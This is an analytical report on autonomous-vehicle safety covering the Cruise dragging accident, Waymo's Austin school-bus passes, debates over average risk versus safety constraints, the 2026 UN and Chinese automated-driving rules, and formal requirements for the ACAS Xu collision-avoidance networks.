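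A learned component predicted where each road user would go next, and 4.8 seconds before the impact its predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own route, not whether the Nissan and the woman might collide, so the robotaxi didn't slow down. Some Cruise staff later dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

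The robotaxi also accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, because the learned component correctly predicted that she would be out of the way before the robotaxi arrived. Koopman objects that accelerating towards somebody leaves less time to react to surprises, and that the robotaxi may have broken the law. California's vehicle code requires a driver who approaches a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to "reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Cruise could argue that the "or" allows alternatives to slowing down, but it's hard to see what other action the robotaxi took.

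Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her. She landed in its lane at that moment, so reacting to her landing would have been too late to prevent contact, although it might have reduced her injuries. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. Exponent still concludes that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its 0.78-second figure.

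The conclusion is better supported for a human driver. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. A driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have had 2.9 seconds. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing the standard of comparison, treating the robotaxi as a machine that can trust its predictions when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, but comparing it with an ordinary person when it brakes late.

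### Pulling over as the designed response

The emergency braking ended with the robotaxi at a standstill, where it should have remained. It stayed there for a twentieth of a second.

Cruise's cars had two main responses to a collision. They could make an emergency stop and stay where they were, or make an "outermost lane stop" by moving to the edge of the road, away from traffic. Cruise intended the second response to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the kind of stopped state that UN rules require automated vehicles to reach. The software chose between the two based on what the car had hit, which side of the car had taken the impact and how severe the collision seemed.

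Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the wrong choice was a functional insufficiency. After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it did not have to recognise a person, but it did have to locate the impact. Its estimate of the woman's position was inaccurate, partly because the car's body hid the area near the bumper from its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The software therefore registered a side collision instead of a frontal one and made the car pull over.

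The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. But a second error, a wrong label for the edge of that lane on its map, led the software to reject the place where it stood. The robotaxi drove on with the woman underneath. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But it is safe only if the car has located anyone it hit. Koopman points out that the engineering association SAE does not require a "minimal risk condition" to carry the lowest possible risk, despite the name. In this case a person was under the car, so the safe response was to stay still, and the manoeuvre designed to reduce risk put that person in danger. Koopman proposes that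 after a collision no car should move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath.

A much cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and a wheel spun. About four seconds after the car set off, the difference between its wheel speeds put it into a *degraded state*. Cruise used five such states, ranging from a minor malfunction that let a car finish its shift to a total loss of the main driving functions, which made it brake to a stop in its lane. Exponent describes an "immediate stop", but Koopman replies that this state called for slowing down gradually, which fits the three seconds the robotaxi took to stop. Without the wheel-speed check, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 30 metres.

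The check worked because it relied on wheel data and not on the perception system, which had lost track of the woman. But Cruise had built the check to catch malfunctions, and it gave no indication that a person was trapped. It would also be a poor safeguard for someone whose body offered too little resistance to make a wheel slip.

Remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have taken about three seconds after the first stop, plus the time somebody needed to understand the scene. Koopman considers a brief wait justified after any detected collision. He suspects that Cruise was under pressure to keep its cars moving, because earlier breakdowns had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had alerted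 them.

### The recall and the penalties

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of its driverless software. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the robotaxi stationary after its first stop. The company estimated from past driving data and simulations that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

By then Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions happen once in 10 million miles on average, the probability of at least one in five million miles is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If they happen once in 100 million miles, the probability is below 5%. One accident can't establish the rate, but it gives some reason to favour the more frequent end of Cruise's range. For a fleet of 950 cars that each drove an assumed 50,000 miles a year, the range would mean between one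 such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

The update did not address the acceleration towards the woman or the late braking. Two weeks after the accident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were taking enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2025), counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. NHTSA noted that the car had taken avoiding action in all five. It closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and that Cruise had gone out of business, and did not set a standard for how a robotaxi should approach people in a crosswalk.

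The penalties mostly concerned what Cruise had told officials. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise's summary of the order, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the second movement at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise staff had played or tried to play a video of the whole event, but connection problems interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. According to its consent order with NHTSA, Cruise also left the dragging out of the crash reports due after one day and after ten days, and first described it on 3 November. Chapman (2024), in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, put the resulting federal penalty at $1.5 million.

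These omissions also mattered for safety. The initial impact could be blamed on another driver, but the second movement exposed a defect in Cruise's own fallback. An official who didn't know about the second movement had no reason to ask Cruise to correct that defect.

### Waymo and the Austin school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, is examining several cases in which Waymo's cars did not. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account of one case, is based on video evidence.

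At about 7.55 in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

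The NTSB has not published what the car's software detected. The car stopped before any other vehicle did, so its software evidently detected a reason to stop. The car's question suggests that the software had probably identified a school bus but had low confidence about the signals. Stopping was right, and asking was reasonable as long as the car stayed where it was. The failure was in the worker's answer. The preliminary account does not disclose how long the worker looked at the scene or which images the worker viewed.

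The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) suggests that the passing traffic prompted the question, but the NTSB reports only the order of events. If The Star is right, the design has a weakness, because other drivers' violations would make the software less certain that it had to stop.

Similar cases had been accumulating for months. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025 after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News. The Star reported that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and December. On 10 December, Waymo informed NHTSA of recall 25E-084, a software update for 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system.

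The incident on East Oltorf Street came a month after the recall. Another, two days later, involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a third, on 25 March, again with children boarding. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem, which seems right. The incident counts don't show how much the update helped, because they also depend on how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. An update to a car's perception also doesn't prevent remote staff in Michigan from giving the car a wrong answer.

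The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the Austin case as ongoing, and as of September 2026 the agency had not determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### A remote worker as the fallback

*Remote assistance* means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. It only helps if the car recognises that it needs help and waits for the answer. The Cruise robotaxi did not recognise that it needed help or wait for an answer. The car in Austin recognised that it needed help and waited, but the person assisting it gave the wrong answer.

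Remote assistance worked better in Santa Monica in January 2026, after a Waymo hit a child on the way to school. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote worker, also in Novi, first called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The worker's response was close to the procedure Koopman recommends after a collision, although the NTSB is still investigating this crash as well.

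In Austin, a mistaken "no" sent an empty car past a bus that children were boarding, whereas a mistaken "yes" would have kept the car waiting for a few minutes. The rule for such a question should make the dangerous error less likely. Suppose that the software and the remote workers each miss active signals on one bus in 100. If the worker alone decides, one active bus in 100 gets a wrong "no". If the car may proceed only when both the software and the worker judge the signals to be off, and their errors are independent, the figure falls to one in 10,000.

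The software's errors and the remote worker's would not be fully independent, because the worker sees the street through the car's own cameras, and glare that hides a bus's lights from the software may also hide them from the worker. The stricter rule would also make cars wait longer at buses whose signals really are off. Operators have a commercial reason to keep these waits short, and the public dislikes blocked streets.

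A remote fallback also depends on a network connection. In August 2023, a line of Cruise robotaxis stalled in San Francisco's North Beach district. Reports attributed the stoppage to a concert elsewhere in the city that had overloaded the mobile network. Unlike a fault in one car's camera, a network failure can leave many cars without help at once, and emergency vehicles may need the road at the same time.

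### Average risk and safety constraints

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, use stranded cars as one of their main examples in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They reject the idea that an automated car is safe enough once it causes less harm overall than human drivers do, a criterion the industry calls a *positive risk balance*. They name Waymo and Cruise as companies that rely on it most in their public statements about safety.

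Average risk can fall while some people's risk rises. In one hypothetical case, automated cars halve total road deaths but double deaths among pedestrians, who gain least from the new cars. If 100 people used to die, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would now die, 40 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would drop from 80 to 10.

Comparisons of crashes per mile also omit some of the harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitively led to an injury, but firefighters lost time and attention that they needed for the emergency. Some of the robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. This fallback lowers the car's risk of a crash but shifts some risk to people waiting for an ambulance. Eleven of the 74 incidents took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency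 calls, so the burden was also uneven.

Koopman and Widen also argue that some conduct remains unacceptable even if it reduces average harm. NHTSA oversaw a recall of a driving system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 9 km/h. Even if a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions, they expect that people would still object to a machine designed to break traffic law, and that its maker would face a negligence claim if it hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

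They would therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*, as shown by a safety case. One constraint could limit total risk. Others could limit the risk to particular groups, forbid certain behaviour or require the car to cope with conditions outside its ODD. A safety case is usually restricted to a given environment, but they drop this restriction. They argue that, with no driver to notice a sudden downpour or a closed road, the car itself has to enforce its limits and respond acceptably when it is outside them. This would close the gap in ISO/IEC's definition that lets a maker exclude difficult conditions on paper without making the car enforce the exclusion.

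Those who would judge robotaxis by their average safety can point to the more than 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. Cruise argued that automated cars could significantly reduce that number over time. If a fleet halved the death rate, a constraint that delayed it would lead to more deaths, even though nobody could name the people who would have survived. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers also make the mistakes for which robotaxis attract attention. A human driver hit the woman in San Francisco first and fled. In Austin, the robotaxi was one of six vehicles that passed the school bus, and the NTSB describes the other five as ordinary passenger vehicles. Judging a robotaxi by its worst incident alone compares it with a perfect driver rather than with human drivers over the same distance.

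The reply depends on accurate crash rates. Operators have the mileage records needed to calculate them, but they also have an interest in the result. Cruise described the San Francisco accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, whereas NHTSA's closing document lists three pedestrian collisions with injuries. The counts may differ because they cover different periods or kinds of driving. A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers also has to match the streets, speeds and times of day, and count minor crashes in the same way for both, which is difficult because human drivers often don't report them.

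Deaths are easier to count, but they are rare. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so an operator would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet does better. Cruise's five million miles were far too few. Injuries are more frequent, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. But a fleet's total mileage combines successive versions of the software, and the latest version, which will carry future passengers, has driven the fewest miles.

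Better statistics would not settle the disagreement, because Koopman and Widen can accept that a fleet lowers average risk and still deny that this is enough. They concede that some constraints might reduce the net benefit of automated cars, or possibly even net safety. How much reduction to accept is a moral question. American regulators already work partly with constraints. NHTSA looks for defects that it can link to a pattern of harm, and according to Koopman and Widen it has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk. The Cruise and Waymo recalls each addressed a specific dangerous behaviour, regardless of how the cars performed otherwise.

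The proposal is weaker on what to do when constraints conflict. For example, Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the software estimates. If a fire engine had approached on Market Street while the woman lay under the Cruise car, that rule would have required the same movement that dragged her. Koopman's rule against moving until everyone's position is clear would have to take precedence. Developers would have to rank such rules in advance and test them in combination, and the car would still need to detect which of them applied.

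## The UN rules for automated driving: operating conditions and fallback in law

Many countries take their vehicle rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which the European Union, China, Japan and the United States take part. Its first rules for self-driving cars, UN Regulation No. 157 of 2020, cover only automated lane keeping. In June 2026 the forum added two much broader texts, which also apply to robotaxis. Regulation No. 157 set many numerical limits, whereas the new texts let the manufacturer set most limits.

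### Lane keeping under Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157 wrote much of the operational design domain (ODD) into law. A car could keep its lane automatically only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was initially 60 km/h, which in practice restricted use to motorway traffic jams. From January 2023, an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

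When the system reaches its limits, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before beginning a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless something has failed severely. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

These figures determine how far ahead the car has to notice a problem. If it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 200 metres from request to standstill at 60 km/h and 520 metres at 130 km/h. A map can show the end of a motorway that far ahead, but a camera can't reliably detect a fog bank half a kilometre away.

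Some of the duties are precise enough to check on a test track. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The rule applies if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The fraction is the distance needed to brake away the speed difference at 6 metres per second squared, divided by that difference, and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, so the car must avoid a collision if the gap is wider than just under 12 metres.

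Regulation No. 157 also imposes general duties. According to a copy in the legal database Lexploria, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The manufacturer has to demonstrate this to inspectors, particularly for conditions that the tests leave out. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes a further clause under which the system must be "free from unreasonable risks" within its declared boundaries. The 2026 texts rely mainly on such clauses, which in 2020 supplemented the numerical requirements.

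### Two texts for two treaties

The forum adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate vehicles differently. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, explains that EU authorities test and approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty based on approvals, and GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that the United States has joined.

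GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a database of vehicle rules, defines the ODD as "the conditions under which an Automated Driving System feature is designed to operate". Because the definition applies to each feature, one car can have several ODDs, for instance one for motorways and another for town streets. Each manufacturer chooses the limits of its own ODDs but, according to Sidley, must describe each ODD by its geographic boundaries, roads, weather, light and other traffic. These categories are much the same as those in ISO 34503.

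A manufacturer has to show that its system is free from *unreasonable risk*, judged against a competent and careful human driver. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this driver is a general concept, and it is up to manufacturers to explain how they apply it, with allowance for national differences. They may combine several methods, none of which is presumed to be better than the others.

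That freedom can determine whether a manufacturer finds the risk reasonable. If a car is safer than careful drivers overall but more dangerous on wet nights, a manufacturer that compares totals would find the risk reasonable, but one that compares each condition separately would not. Figures for careful drivers are also hard to obtain, because ordinary crash records include drunk and distracted drivers. Average drivers are an easier standard to beat than the careful drivers the rules describe.

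The stopped state at the end of a fallback is now called a *mitigated risk condition*. GlobalAutoRegs records that late amendments to the GTR replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to this condition. The new name is more accurate, since Koopman had objected that a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest possible risk. The rules set out when a car must reach the condition but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, not how it gets there or where it stops. The guidance describes a full stop with the parking brake on, and its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

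### From ordinary driving to a failed handover

In normal situations, the system must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving, and its driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", according to the draft that Sidley quotes. The word "cause" raises the same difficulty as "lead to" in ISO/IEC's definition of safety. In a critical situation, when the system cannot avoid a collision, it must try to make the collision less severe.

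Negotiators also disagreed about whom the car has to protect. Sentient Futures, which took part in the talks, wanted the definition of other road users to include animals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. An annex already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The experts postponed the question.

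A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists reasons why a car may need to fall back to a mitigated risk condition, including faults, collisions, departures from the ODD, failed handovers and remote termination. Remote termination means somebody outside the car disables a feature.

Some features rely on a *fallback user*, a person in the car who must be ready to take over, and others need nobody. Earlier guidance suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard at the edge of the ODD, which seems backwards, because nobody in the car may be able to correct a bad stop. The engineering association SAE objected, and in its correction, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving the ODD. The negotiators had not fully explored how their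 fallbacks would differ, and GlobalAutoRegs records that they recommended leaving an explanation for the next phase of work.

Regulation No. 157 starts a ten-second clock with the transition demand, but the new texts are unclear about when a system-initiated handover begins. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) therefore submitted amendments for a meeting in October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Under these amendments, an early notice to get ready would not start the handover procedure. Once the procedure starts, the car would give a visible signal with a sound or vibration, and intensify the warning if the person does not react. It would keep safe control until the handover is complete and reduce its own steering and braking gradually.

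The same group wants a stricter test of whether the person is ready. The person would have to be physically able to reach the controls and to have responded appropriately, but could look at any of several areas relevant to driving instead of a single one. If time runs out, the car would have to end the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. For features with a fallback user, the group also wants the rules to require a mitigated risk condition when there was too little time for a handover from the start. The need for such an amendment to the adopted texts is surprising, since an inattentive driver is the most predictable reason for a handover to fail.

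The rules for where a car should stop are also unsettled. Under guidance drafted in July 2026, a fallback counts as failed if the system doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case defines. The drafters removed provisions about the choice of stopping place and postponed dealing with cases in which that place may have contributed to a collision. If a car stops just beyond a blind bend, as its manufacturer planned, the fallback might therefore not count as failed.

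Stopping doesn't end the danger, because a car can move off again, as the Cruise and Waymo cars did. The British paper lists as an open question what a car must do after it reaches a mitigated risk condition. In a separate paper, the United Kingdom suggests that requirements may be needed for what a car does when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

### Why the manufacturer has to make an argument

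In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely less on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria than on a safety management system, a safety case and reports from vehicles in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The European Union had already given a reason for part of this approach in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles: the systems are so complex that manufacturers need to supplement tests with documentation that shows the absence of unreasonable risk.

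If an ODD has ten variables with five values each, there are almost ten million combinations. At one minute per combination, a test car would have to drive without a break for nearly 19 years to meet each combination once. Developers can also train a network on the scenarios in a published test, and it may then pass without having become much better at anything else.

A *safety management system* is the set of responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control safety, from development through use on the road. Sidley reports that the draft requires periodic internal and external audits of this system. The safety case is the argument that a particular driving system is safe, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible and identify the simulations' limits. After launch, they must monitor the vehicles,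 investigate dangerous events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis.

A safety case gives the authority the claim and its evidence together. Hawkins's 95% detection rate for stop signs would be a weak legal pass mark because it doesn't show how missed frames cluster. With a safety case, an inspector could ask how often the car misses a sign entirely, and reject the argument if the manufacturer has no answer.

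### Who checks the argument

One objection is that manufacturers argue for the safety of their own products. They choose the ODD, the method of comparison with a careful driver and the evidence, and they lose money if the conclusion is unfavourable. Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. A track test covers less, but if the vehicle hits the dummy, the manufacturer can't argue that it passed.

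The rules address this in several ways. Authorities assess whether the test environments are suitable, and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. Vehicles must carry a recorder for safety-related data that is protected against manipulation and can be read through an electronic interface. In countries that apply Regulation No. 185, the manufacturer also needs approval before it can sell the vehicle. A recorder might have made it harder to omit the second movement in San Francisco, if an official had known to ask for the data.

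The United Kingdom found that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements, and that some of its assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. The British paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, asks whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. An inspector with no instructions for checking a requirement may have to accept the manufacturer's account.

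ETSC raised a related concern about draft EU rules on automated driving. It said an audit was not enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic rules, and wanted tests in real traffic there. The same concern applies to the UN rules. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for learning foreign right-of-way rules without checking whether its car follows them.

In-service reports may be a better check because they describe what the cars have done, but their value depends on what must be reported. Reductions in safety margins are useful to report because they can appear before anyone is hurt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposed revision of the guidance deletes references to an identified reduction in safety margins and to exceeding overall thresholds for exposure to hazards.

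The European Commission is studying such early measures and has applied two of them to an American collection of driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous on this measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. The drivers were human, so the Commission still has to find out whether the same measures give warning of an automated car's mistakes, since a network that overlooks a pedestrian may still keep a safe distance from the car in front.

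In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology, which is fair. A safety case is the better main instrument for a robotaxi in a city, but it can be combined with fixed minimum tests, which can be as precise as the cut-in formula in Regulation No. 157.

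### Learned components and updates

The new rules don't require or exclude any particular technology. Their requirements apply to the driving system as a whole, whether engineers wrote its driving rules by hand or a neural network learned them. This avoids tying the law to one generation of software, but the safety case then has to cover the special problems of learned components.

One such problem is how to handle changes to a model. According to an overview of AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn while on the road. Developers who retrain a network have to repeat the validation and assessment before sending the new version to vehicles as a controlled update. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities focus instead on how a company manages data, training, testing and changes to its models. This would save work by avoiding AI tests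 for individual products and re-approval of model updates. But a retrained network can lose an ability it had before, and a well-run company would still have to test for that.

Japan has asked for a discussion of *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from camera images to decisions. Japan lists flexible responses and less dependence on detailed maps among the benefits. The concerns are limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Hawkins could derive a requirement for a stop-sign detector because his vehicle had one. An end-to-end model may have no separate output for stop signs, so its developers would have to base the safety argument on how the car behaves at junctions. Japan plans to identify the issues before considering amendments.

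### Where a car may drive and what it must do there

An ODD can allow a lorry to drive on motorways in the rain without giving testers a standard for how much room it should leave when it changes lanes. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) identify this as an unresolved gap in safety assurance in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. All three work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, and the paper gives their own views.

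They propose to specify *behavioural competencies*. Each consists of a behaviour, the conditions in which the vehicle must show it, and the criteria for judging it. Their example is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds, or about 58 metres. Testers can create a family of scenarios from one competency by varying the rain, the speed and the traffic.

The paper lists 21 behaviours: eight for motorways, eight for towns and five for freight hubs, where lorries queue and dock. Each description includes what triggers the behaviour, when it begins and ends, what the vehicle has to detect and how to measure the result. The list is illustrative. It includes stop signs and emergency vehicles but omits responding to a stopped school bus and staying put after a collision, the two behaviours that failed in Austin and San Francisco.

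Shinde and colleagues also judge every behaviour by safety, compliance with rules, comfort and efficiency, without ranking the four. This may usefully remind a development team that the goals conflict. A safety requirement needs a ranking, because otherwise delivering on time could be weighed against keeping a wider gap to other traffic.

The UN negotiators had faced a similar problem. GlobalAutoRegs records that in April 2026 WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, pointed out that the ODD includes no definition of traffic behaviour and proposed correcting a sentence in the guidance that assumed otherwise. The general duties in the UN rules narrow the gap, since a car must not cause a collision anywhere in its ODD, but they don't specify the 58 metres for the tester.

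### China's order of stopping places

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where no one has to. China's representative had told the UN negotiators in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

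The fallback rules are an example of this additional detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 3 car whose user fails to take over must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it. It must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The user can intervene at any time, but can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle. A Level 4 car stops in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

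A tester can check this order of preference more easily than the open-ended UN rule, and stopping at the roadside is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane. But Exponent found no failure in the car in the Cruise accident, so an exception that depends on how severe a failure is might not have kept that car from pulling over. China should add a person near or under the car as a reason not to move.

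### Dates and the American position

The Chinese standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Regulation No. 185 is likely to take effect earlier. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty on 30 July 2026, and the regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says entry into force was expected within about a month, which doesn't fit the treaty procedure. The forum is due to adopt the guidance document in March 2027. The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, so negotiators will have to settle many of the open questions through amendments, with drafts due by January 2029.

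GTR No. 26 does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published while the text was still a draft, explains that each party to the 1998 treaty is expected to begin that process, and to notify the forum in writing if it finds it can't incorporate the regulation. The United States supported the GTR, but Sidley considered it almost certain that the country would not adopt the text as law. American vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and "unreasonable risk" is hard to put in that form. When Sidley wrote in March 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal regulation of automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced that February, was meant to replace the differing state rules with a federal framework.

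NHTSA has begun to revise its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters, including safety cases, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it.

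## ACAS Xu: an aircraft collision-avoidance requirement written as formulas

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become a popular test case for mathematical proofs about neural networks, partly because engineers can write its requirements as inequalities. They can do this because a few numbers describe the situation when two aircraft approach each other. The UN rules, by contrast, leave each manufacturer to explain what a careful driver would do.

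### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to improve on the collision warnings that large commercial aircraft already have. It has seven inputs: the distance ρ from the drone to the other aircraft, called the *intruder*; the direction θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ, both relative to the drone's heading; the speeds of both aircraft; the time τ until they lose vertical separation; and the previous advisory. The output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone need not turn. The other four advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

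The developers calculated the advisories in advance by treating an encounter as a series of decisions with partly random results. They stored the results in a table that scores each advisory in many situations, with the lowest score marking the best advisory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, while Pagetti gave it as 4 gigabytes in a 2023 talk at the Toulouse AI institute ANITI. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table is too large for current aircraft computers and describes neural networks trained to reproduce its scores.

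There are 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, has 300 hidden nodes in six layers, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Julian and colleagues found that the networks performed as well as the table in simulations.

The researchers can use the table as a specification to check their networks against, which the developers of a pedestrian detector don't have. The table is incomplete, though, because it lists scores only for a finite grid of situations, and the networks also produce scores for the situations between the grid points.

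### A near miss in numbers

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, which usually means that two aircraft are within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) keeps the 500 feet but replaces the vertical limit with τ = 0, because the system works with a time rather than an altitude. A near mid-air collision is a hazardous state but not yet a harm, since both aircraft may fly on undamaged.

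The operating conditions are also precisely defined. The networks' training covered distances up to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second, and all angles. ISO/IEC's definition of safety, which requires that no run in the defined conditions lead to a dangerous state, can therefore be written as a statement that a computer can check.

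These ranges leave out much that matters in flight, such as sensor errors and intruders that turn. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a more systematic way to derive an ODD. The paper applies this method to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that also uses neural networks for compression, and the resulting ODD is more detailed than earlier ones for the same use.

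### Ten requirements and a solver

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements, each of which links a range of inputs to a condition on the output scores. The third, in feet, radians and feet per second, is:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, vₒ ≥ 980 and vᵢ ≥ 960, then s₀ > min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄).

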